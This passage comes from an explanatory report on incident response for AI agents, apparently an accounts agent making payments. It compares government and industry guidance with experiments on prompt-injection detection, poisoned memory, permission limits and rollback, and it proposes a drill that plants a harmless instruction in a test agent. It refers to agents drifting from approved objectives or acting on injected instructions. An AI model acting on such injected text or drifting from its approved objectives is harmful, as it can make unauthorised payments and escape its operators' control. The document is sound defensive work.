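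The Australian-led guidance focuses on preparation. It recommends comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before the agent acts, automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and keeping earlier versions to return to. The agencies say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out the accounts agent. The guidance reports no tests of this advice, but some experiments are relevant.

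| Advice | Source | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare objectives with an approved specification | Australian Signals Directorate | The detectors described earlier were tested on injections, not gradual drift |
| Restrict permissions automatically after odd behaviour | Australian Signals Directorate | Researchers have tested limits set in advance, but not this response |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Australian Signals Directorate | Kolluri and colleagues counted requests but had no human participants |
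| Filter malicious content from what the agent reads | Coalition for Secure AI | Zhang and colleagues tested this before each action, with good results |
| Return the agent to an earlier state | Both | El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this only where the agent had changed nothing |
| Clean or reset poisoned memory | Coalition for Secure AI | Zhang and colleagues tested blocking its effects, not cleaning it afterwards |

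The evidence is strongest on what to do before an agent acts and weakest on the work after a bad payment. A firm can partly make up for this by rehearsing its response. The Australian-led guidance recommends testing response procedures, and the Coalition suggests quarterly discussion exercises as well as practical drills that measure response times. In a drill, the firm could plant a harmless instruction in a test copy of the accounts agent and let the agent make several simulated payments. It could then time how long staff take to pause the agent and count how many of the payments they find.
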